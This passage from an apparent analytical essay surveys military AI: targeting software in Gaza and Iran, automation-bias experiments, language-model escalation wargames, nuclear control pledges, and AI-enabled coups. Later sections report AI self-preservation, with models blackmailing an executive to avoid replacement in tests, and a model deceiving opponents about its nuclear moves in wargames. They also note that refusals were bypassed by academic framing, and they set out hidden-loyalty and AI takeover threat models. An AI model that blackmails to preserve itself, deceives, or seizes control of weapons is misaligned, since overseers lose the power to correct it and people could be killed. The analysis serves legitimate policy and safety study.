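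In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) similarly argue, citing a Washington Post investigation, that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This would shift responsibility from a hurried officer to whoever set the threshold. It wouldn't necessarily make the process more careful, because someone who lowers the threshold can add thousands of people to the list with one decision, without considering any of them individually.

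*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concluded that the tools had been more about speed than accuracy, but that nobody could fully judge the reports without access to the systems. Later critics nevertheless went further. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found Lavender in breach of the law of war. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argued that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Daniel's argument does not depend on the disputed 20 seconds, because if an army approves each strike separately, each decision may look reasonable and nobody may ever have to defend the bombardment as a whole.

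### Why rules for autonomous weapons miss decision-support systems

Human Rights Watch has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2012, but it accepts that Lavender and the Gospel are not autonomous weapons. The two systems supply information, and a person separately decides on an attack and carries it out, so formally the software neither selects nor engages a target.

The Red Cross's proposed treaty would prohibit a drone that searched Gaza for men who matched a statistical profile and attacked them, but not a program that searched the whole population for such men and passed their names to an officer who approved them all. Similarly, the senior review in the Pentagon's directive applies to autonomous weapons but not to software that recommends targets for ordinary bombs. Limits on how long and where a weapon can operate would do little to restrict such software, which can search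 for months from a computer room.

The general law still applies, whatever the software. An officer who attacks based on a score without taking feasible steps to check it breaches the duty of precaution. The law also presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and a resemblance to known militants does not seem enough by itself to remove that doubt. But these duties apply to the officer when deciding whether to attack. They don't require anyone to test the program beforehand the way the directive requires engineers to test a weapon.

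An Australian Army officer describes this gap in a 2026 article for The Cove, the army's site for professional discussion. In the opening scene, a commander receives a recommendation from an ally's model, with a stated confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, but neither built the model or can audit it, and Australian doctrine doesn't specify what they should check. The article argues that the problem would be the same if Lavender's operators had 200 seconds instead of 20, or if its error rate was 1 per cent instead of 10. Some lawyers also ask whether states should repeat their legal review when a model is retrained or replaced, since the approved program may no longer be the one in use.

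One possible remedy is to extend the rules for autonomous weapons to all software that contributes to targeting. This would cover Lavender, but also maps, translation programs and the databases armies use to avoid hitting hospitals. It seems better to regulate how targets are approved, by requiring evidence that does not come from the program, enough time to examine that evidence, and a record of who examined it. Such a rule would apply whether the recommendation came from software or from a human analyst with a poor reason.

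### The pace of targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Drawing on a Bloomberg report from the war's first week, Kahn and colleagues write that American commanders reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sensors and uses image recognition to help identify targets. It reportedly brought senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

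Before the war, an American army corps had used Maven with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This bears on the earlier argument that control in a modern army is spread over many people. When 2,000 people handle a target, an analyst who knows the street may notice that a building has become a clinic. With 20, this is much less likely, but people also have fewer opportunities to garble information as they pass it on.

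At a pace of 1,000 targets a day, a headquarters with 20 people working 12 hours each would have an average of about 14 minutes of staff time per target for everything from finding it to choosing the bomb. With 2,000 people, it would have 24 hours per target. Software does much of the work that used to fill those hours, so the loss of care may be smaller than the ratio suggests, but a person can't independently check in 14 minutes a conclusion that used to take a day to reach.

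The effect on civilians is much harder to establish than the pace. To attribute a death to the software, investigators would have to show that it proposed the target, that the proposal was wrong, and that people working without it would probably have noticed the error. An out-of-date map, for example, can mislead human planners too. Kahn and colleagues do not link any civilian death to a recommendation by Maven, and Just Security cites the war only as an example of AI automating or advising on steps before and after someone fires a weapon. Speed is a good reason to suspect that checks were cursory and to demand the records, but it is not evidence that a particular strike went wrong because of AI.

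### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the researchers know the right answer and what the adviser recommended. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment on military decisions, which surveyed about 9,000 adults in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail.

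After five practice rounds with feedback, each respondent identified ten aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and each picture showed only some of the aircraft's features. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the respondent could keep their first choice or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

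Respondents switched their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate amount about 25 per cent, and those with the most about 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. In their account, beginners distrust the algorithm, people who have used AI a bit trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

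This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. Some of the advice was right, so a person who switched may have been correcting a mistake. The switching rate measures all of the adviser's influence, and automation bias is only the harmful part. Respondents also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

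### Robots that advise people to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) designed a harsher test in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants played a drone operator and saw eight aerial pictures, one at a time, for about two-thirds of a second each. Each picture was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had shown enemies, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them beforehand that mistakes could cause children to suffer and die.

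The robot gave random advice, disagreeing with participants half the time whether they were right or wrong. Although it had introduced itself as fallible, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where it disagreed in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and in 67.3 per cent in an online version with 423. Their accuracy in these cases fell from about 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. Whether the robot looked human made little difference.

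Participants still used some judgment. If people who were right 72 per cent of the time had reversed 58 per cent of their answers at random, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent. It fell only to 54 per cent because participants were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests they took the consequences seriously.

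The robot's influence was very strong, but the task was unusual. Participants could not look at the symbol again after it vanished, and nobody told them how they were doing. They had only a faint memory to weigh against the opinion of a robot they rated as more capable than themselves. An intelligence officer can usually replay a video or ask a colleague. The experiment is therefore a good model of operators who have no way to check, but not of those who could check and don't bother. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledged that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and called for tests on soldiers and police.

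### Military cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues addressed part of that challenge by giving the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent.

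These percentages appear to count all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, including those where the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for other differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets still followed it 8.3 per cent of the time, less than half the public's rate of 18.2 per cent. The cadets were also, sensibly, nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had been extensively tested.

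Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the result, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and someone who can do a task needs less advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation but may not rule it out, because five rounds measure skill only crudely. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became common in that time.

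The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. If true, this matters, because people can also die when an operator ignores a good warning, as on the Vincennes. But the researchers counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. The number of trials is about what it would be if they had included every easier round with an algorithm, and in many of those the cadet was presumably already right and the algorithm agreed. The 45 per cent figure is therefore probably weak evidence of distrust.

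Another study of cadets, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), tested their moral judgment. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant, which was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Saving all the civilians would lead to six million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers would lead to four million. The other three options were compromises between these two.

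After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The share was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot or a human, so the cadets were not especially swayed by advice from a machine. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of them returned to their original answer. This suggests that advice can sway the judgment of how much civilian harm is acceptable, which the law of war leaves to the commander. But the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because the researchers asked them again.

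### What this says about trained crews

None of these experiments tested an experienced targeting team in a war. The cadets were students, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A real operator may have years of training, but may also be exhausted, under fire or afraid of a superior who wants more targets. These differences could have opposite effects, so it isn't safe to assume that soldiers would do better or worse than the volunteers.

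*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of automation bias and found that it was much weaker, or absent, when experts in other professions performed a task from their own work. Several of the studies that found a strong effect had used online workers who had no knowledge of the task and good reason to finish quickly. This suggests that a specialist who has time to examine each target may be less prone to the bias. An officer ordered to get through a list of thousands of names may have more in common with the online workers.

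In both the aircraft and the drone experiments, people gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, whereas an officer who approves a recommended target sees the recommendation first and may never form an independent opinion. The experiments could therefore underestimate the problem. They also did not test errors of omission, where a person overlooks a danger because the system gave no alert. For example, an officer might not notice a family that the software failed to count.

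More accurate software can weaken human checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program is wrong in 100 of 1,000 recommendations and its operator catches half the mistakes, so 50 get through. A better program is wrong in only ten, but its operator has come to trust it and catches just one, so nine get through. The better program is preferable, but its safety comes almost entirely from the software, and an army that cited the operator as a safeguard would be claiming protection that the operator barely provides.

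### Measures that could improve checking

The best-supported measures against overtrust make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite research on "cognitive forcing functions", such as imposing a pause before the recommendation appears or showing it only if the user asks. These reduced overtrust in an experiment, but the task was planning healthy meals. In Holbrook and colleagues' own study, the robot strongly influenced people even though they had already committed to an answer, which suggests that such measures would not be enough if the operator had no other information to rely on.

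Explaining a program's recommendations is a less certain remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the most effective designs encourage users to verify a recommendation independently. It also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. If a program shows an officer that it marked a man because of his phone contacts, the officer learns the reason but gets no new evidence that the man is a fighter.

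The article on The Cove turns this into procedures for a military unit. The legal officer would use evidence that does not come from the AI to check whether the target is lawful. A second officer would have to approve strikes expected to cause more than a certain level of civilian harm, and the unit would record which model made the recommendation and what people did to verify it. Nobody has yet shown that these proposals work. Armies could test them in exercises by adding false targets to the list and counting how many are approved. Airports already do something similar by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images their staff inspect.

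All such checks take time, which is the usual argument against them. Using the figures reported from Gaza, one officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names could approve them all in about 206 hours. At two minutes each, the work would take about 1,233 hours, or ten eight-hour days for a team of 15. At an hour each, 100 officers would finish in less than seven weeks. An army drawing up a list of people to bomb in their homes can usually take that time, unlike a gun crew facing an incoming missile.

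## 2020 to 2026: Tests of the escalation argument, and newer warnings about power and loss of control

AI researchers had warned that fast autonomous weapons on opposing sides could start a war neither government wanted, but they had supported this mainly with scenarios and a comparison to the stock market. From 2020, researchers tested the warning in wargames, first with human players and later with language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Other writers came to worry less about accidents than about which people or AI systems would command an automated army.

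### RAND's wargame of 2020

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the American research organisation RAND reported on a wargame set in a future East Asia, where China, the United States and its allies all had large numbers of autonomous weapons. Players could change how much freedom their machines had, and some did so to signal resolve. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, recounts the main moves:

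1. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched.
2. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
4. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
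5. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at both fleets, which withdrew with casualties. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But the moves above seem to have resulted more from misunderstanding than from excessive speed. Nobody on the American side knew what the lone destroyer meant, and China apparently thought that sinking uncrewed ships was a low-risk step. The attack on the crewed submarine, which turned a conflict between machines into one that killed people, seems to have been a deliberate human choice.

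RAND expected the least escalation when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side, and the most when machines make the decisions and people are in danger. An incident in June 2019 supports the first expectation. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. However, the same reasoning makes drones tempting targets, and in the game the more cautious side let China decide when to escalate.

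A single game cannot show how likely any of this is. Different players might have ignored the destroyer, and because the weapons were imaginary, the result is better evidence of how people expect to behave around such machines than of how the machines would behave. The game also ended before anyone had to make peace. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warned that if combat becomes too fast for people to follow, they may lose control over ending a war as well as over escalation.

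### Language models in command

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations, loosely based on real ones, interacting over 14 days. In each simulation, the same language model controlled all eight. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

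They scored each de-escalatory action at −2, ordinary diplomacy at 0, military posturing at 4, non-violent escalation at 12, violence at 28 and a nuclear strike at 60. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 escalated most among the ordinary models, with its average score in the peaceful scenario rising from about 10 to 26. Between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of its actions were nuclear, whereas GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without training to follow instructions or avoid harm used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, once with the stated reason, "We have it! Let's use it."

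The scale accounts for some of the apparent aggression. A nation that made one conciliatory move and one show of force each day would score 2 and appear to be escalating. The scoring does not explain the increase over time, but for most models that increase was too small to be statistically significant. The nuclear strikes are harder to explain away, although the models that made them date from 2023 and are now outdated.

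In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied that users could fix much of the problem. They repeated the peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Reducing the randomness of the model's output almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

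Their result is useful to a careful staff officer, but if fewer than 50 extra words can halve a model's aggression, a careless or hawkish officer can presumably increase it just as easily. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, which matters because a country that never escalates may lose.

### Comparing models with human experts

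Neither study had human players, so neither could show that models are more dangerous than the people they might advise. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then used it regardless of their advice. It misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and the teams had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating a team's discussion.

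GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched the experts less closely. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. But all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, so it is too simple to call them more warlike. The experts could be aggressive too, and human teams that acted aggressively in the first round did so again in the second in 94 per cent of cases.

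The models were much worse at disagreeing. Their simulated advisers took turns making short statements and nearly always agreed, even after the researchers told them to argue. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's decisions. A president who asked such a system for a range of opinions would mostly get the same opinion repeated.

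The researchers varied what they told the human teams about the AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither had a statistically significant effect on the experts' choices. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the Pentagon's standard of appropriate human judgment relies on commanders giving a weapon more freedom when the weapon and its crew warrant it, and these experts didn't clearly do so.

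### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Over 21 games and 329 turns, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew it was a mistake.

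At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far, by choosing a nuclear attack or a final warning, that a single accident pushed it into all-out war.

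The rules encouraged much of this. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not count against a player. Under these rules, a model that gave ground was playing badly. Wiener had warned in 1960 about learning from war games that reward the wrong things.

Differences between games with the same rules are more informative. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of them. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so time pressure may not fully explain the change. Still, anyone who had tested the model only without deadlines would have greatly underestimated how far it could escalate.

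In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models appear much less likely to escalate. Eight models answered 9,514 versions of 151 nuclear-policy questions, five times each. In the questions about escalation, they recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, 1.9 per cent of the time.

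These figures conflict less with Payne's than they seem to. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had only a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, and the chances were independent, 47 per cent of games would include at least one strike. If the chance were 10 per cent, 96 per cent of games would. Real decisions affect one another, but a small risk in each piece of advice can still become a large one over a long crisis.

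### Why a simulated crisis may mislead

The wording of a simulation can change the outcome as much as the strategic situation does. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent. The instructions described the country's leaders as expecting to win and left out any mention of civilians. Five models recommended a launch in most runs, regardless of the prompt's language. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English but never in Japanese. Instructing it to write out its analysis in English raised the figure to 93 per cent, while instructing it to reason in Japanese instead lowered it to 37 per cent.

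A real crisis also differs from all these tests in other ways. A president can telephone the enemy, wait for better information or ask a general who disagrees. The models chose from a list, and nobody suffered from their choices. Their training included much Cold War strategy and perhaps many stories about nuclear war. Researchers also cannot check their simulations against the historical record, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. These limits make it a mistake to read Payne's 95 per cent as a forecast.

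The inconsistency is more likely to carry over to real use, because it matters even if the model only gives advice. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. They shuffled the options and allowed some randomness in the output, so a stricter setting would probably make the answers more consistent. But a model that always gives the same answer to one wording may still change it when an officer rephrases the question, and officers in a crisis will not all use the same words.

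The tests therefore moderately support keeping language models away from decisions about force, and more weakly support the claim that these models would start wars. The tests provide almost no evidence about the simpler software in a drone, which does not reason about credibility. The fear that two such systems will shoot at each other by mistake is still based mainly on the Patriot and Aegis accidents and on how their successors would interact.

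### The promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons

Governments have made stronger promises of human control over nuclear weapons than over any others. In June 2022 Britain said it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. That summer the United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The American nuclear review published that October repeated the commitment and applied it to decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

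China made a similar but briefer commitment on 16 November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some promise of this kind.

American law came later and is fairly weak. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to bar federal spending on launching nuclear weapons through an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress. In December 2024 Congress instead adopted a statement of policy in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The statement is harder for a later president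 to drop than a White House document, but it creates no inspectors or penalties.

The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader could keep to it while relying entirely on software to determine whether an attack was under way. The three Western governments also promised human involvement in actions that inform the decision, which should include warning of an attack. But an officer who reads out a computer's conclusion is still involved, and the automation-bias experiments found that people in that position may add very little.

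Earlier work by RAND had pointed out that an AI could influence escalation by advising people, even if it had no connection to the launchers. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) described a scenario in which an assistant fed false information leads commanders to launch. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued that such tools would be fundamentally destabilising because they would replace human empathy, creativity and critical thinking. That claim is too sweeping, because software with data on the sun's position might have alerted Petrov that the false alarm he faced in 1983 was glare.

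American officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because separate sources of information disagreed. An AI system that combines all the sensor data into a single assessment and sends it to everyone could remove this check, because each post would see the same number and their agreement would not confirm the warning. A useful rule would keep at least one source of warning outside the AI system and give the people who monitor that source the authority to object, but none of the public promises requires this.

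Even accurate AI could make nuclear war more likely. North Korea, China and Russia move some of their missiles on vehicles so that an enemy can't find them all. The workshops behind Defense One's report concluded that if AI made those missiles even modestly easier to find, these countries might feel much less secure. In a crisis, a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early, and it could do so with a person in charge at every step.

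The promises also cover little of what happens after a launch. RAND described a Russian project, Status-6, for a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour. Radio barely works under water, so the drone would avoid defences on its own. A journey of 6,000 kilometres would take 60 hours, and two governments could agree on a ceasefire in that time but be unable to recall the drone. Missiles can't be recalled either, but they arrive within about half an hour.

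A government might also decide that the promise weakens its threats. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because people have less chance to back down. That gives a state with a small arsenal, or one that expects an attack on its leaders, a motive to automate.

### Soldiers who refuse

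A person in the loop protects the people a weapon is aimed at. Relying on human soldiers also protects a country's own citizens, because a ruler who wants to use force against them needs soldiers who will obey. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

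*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants. If machines could do their work, a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI company might seize power with very few helpers, even in an established democracy. The report focuses on future systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. It describes three ways these systems would make a coup easier: a leader could make them loyal to one person, someone could hide a secret loyalty in them, or a small group could keep the most powerful ones for itself.

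A coup that needs fewer helpers is less likely to be exposed. Suppose that each person asked to join has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and exposing the plot. If the plotters need 100 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.6 per cent. If they need only ten, it is 60 per cent. This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but real soldiers watch one another before deciding, so they tend to refuse together or not at all.

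That is one reason not to rely on them too heavily. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it, but other commanders obeyed and their soldiers killed hundreds of people or more. Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that robots would not refuse such an order. The newer argument is about the survival of democratic government as well as the safety of a particular crowd.

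Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought this argument to a wider public with his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he listed four technologies that autocrats could use to oppress their citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI that gives strategic advice. He argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

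He did not conclude that democracies should do without autonomous weapons. The Decoder reports that he found these weapons and strategic AI harder to judge than the other two technologies, and worried mainly that there would be too few "fingers on the button". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he wanted them developed very cautiously, with accountability and safeguards for everyone. His position makes demands on elected governments too, since a president with sole command of a large swarm would have the kind of power he fears.

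An optimist can answer that engineers could build the refusal into the software. A drone could reject orders to fire on its own country's citizens, or to act after a court has ruled an order unlawful. If this worked, it would be better than relying on conscience, because nobody can frighten or bribe a drone and every copy would refuse. In Beijing, the government only had to find other troops.

But whoever controls the machines' software updates could stop them from refusing orders. A general who could install new software on the night of a coup would not need to persuade anyone, and a hidden loyalty could go undetected in ordinary tests because it would not affect a machine's behavior until then. Plotters also tend to claim that they are acting lawfully. In 1991, the Soviet coup plotters announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. A machine that relied on official news would have had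 no basis for disobeying them, while soldiers in Moscow could see the crowd and talk to people in it.

The refusals of present models are also easy to get around. Touchent found that several of the nine models, Claude Sonnet in particular, often would not answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Engineers may well do better by building a narrow set of rules into a weapon than by relying on a general chatbot. But armies will resist any rule that an enemy could trigger with a forged court order, and a commander who needs the weapon to work tomorrow has a reason to ask for an override.

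### A system with aims its makers did not intend

An AI-enabled coup needs an ambitious person to start it. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that such a person would also make it much easier for an AI system to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the system and would have few people left to keep it in check.

The fear that AI could act against everyone, including its owners, goes back at least to Wiener. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside gave a modern version in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Applied to weapons, the argument runs roughly as follows:

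1. Developers train advanced AI by rewarding results, and do not write its aims directly. It may therefore learn an aim that differs from the one they wanted.
2. Whatever the aim, a system can usually pursue it better with more resources and if nobody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gain power and to hide this from people who would object.
3. Competition pushes armies to automate weapons, and then the command systems that direct them, before anyone can verify what those systems are aiming at.
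4. A system that gained control of an automated army could use force to prevent people from correcting it, and there would be no soldiers in between to disobey.

There is some evidence for the second step. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models played an office assistant that discovered a plan to replace it and compromising facts about the executive responsible. Some models blackmailed the executive in as many as 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave few alternatives, so the result shows that models can behave like this, but not that they often do. In Payne's games, Claude repeatedly took more extreme nuclear actions than it had announced. This was deception, but it served the role Payne had given it. Neither experiment shows that models have a lasting desire for power.

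*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control without any rebellion by machines. Governments have had to consider their citizens' interests to some extent because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines fill those roles, governments have less reason to listen, and each decision to automate may look sensible at the time. Automating the army would be one part of a much wider change, and a treaty on weapons would slow only that part.

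A common reply is that a dangerous AI would not need existing weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that such an AI could obtain money, get people to act for it and devise its own weapons. If so, keeping soldiers in charge of drones would do little to protect against such an AI, and people who fear it should work on limiting the AI itself.

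The reply is strong for a system of that kind. A much weaker system could not keep control of an army it had seized, since people would soon cut its power supply. Autonomous weapons matter most for systems in between, which could break into a military network and coordinate thousands of drones but could not build a factory or design a disease without help. Nobody knows how wide that range is or how quickly AI will pass through it. Limits on weapons could prevent a disaster and allow time to notice the problem if that takes years, but they would hardly help if it takes weeks.

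### Matching the limit to the danger

These arguments are often combined into one case against autonomous weapons, but they support different rules.

| Danger | Approval of every shot | Cap on numbers | Rules on who can command a force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines start a battle by mistake | Helps most, if people have time to check | Reduces the damage | Little effect |
| A leader launches nuclear weapons on bad advice | Does not correct the advice | Little effect | Helps if someone with separate information must agree |
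| A small group seizes power | Helps only if many independent people give approval | Helps if the cap is low | Helps most |
| An AI system turns weapons on people | Fails if the system can forge approval | Helps if the cap is low | Helps if the system cannot reach all the weapons |

The rule campaigners have discussed most, requiring a person to approve every shot, does the least to prevent a coup. If each operator can approve 1,000 shots a day, a leader needs only ten loyal operators to approve 10,000. A rule against coups has to ensure that many people who do not owe their jobs to the same leader can refuse. It could exempt a ship's automatic missile-defence guns, because nobody can take over a country with them.

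To guard against an AI system with its own aims, the physical design of the controls matters more than the number of people involved. The system could imitate an approval sent as a message through the command network. A switch that an operator must close by hand, on a circuit the network can't reach, is much harder to defeat, though it would not stop an operator who supports a coup.

Caps on the number of weapons would help against mass killing, coups and loss of control, but they would also make it harder for countries to defend themselves. Ukraine needs enormous numbers of drones to hold off a larger army, and a force big enough to stop an invasion is probably big enough to occupy its own country's capital. Few governments under threat would accept a cap low enough to prevent such a coup.

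Rules about who commands the weapons are less demanding. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct a large army of AI systems. A state could divide its drones among separate commands, each with its own software and its own keys for updates, so that no single general or faulty model could control them all. This would slow coordination, which armies will dislike for the same reasons they chose to automate. It might hinder armies less to lock the weapons so that they work inside the country's own borders only with the consent of parliament or a court, although a country already fighting an invader on its own soil would have to lift that restriction immediately.

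## 2025 and 2026: AI companies and the United States government dispute the limit

Armies now buy much of their most capable AI from private companies, and those companies can set their own limits. In June 2018, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Thousands of its employees had protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to analyse drone footage. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, and two of its executives wrote that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

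In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove a contractual restriction from its terms for military users. Because the customer has also signed it, a contractual restriction is harder to change than a public promise, which a company can withdraw whenever it likes.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

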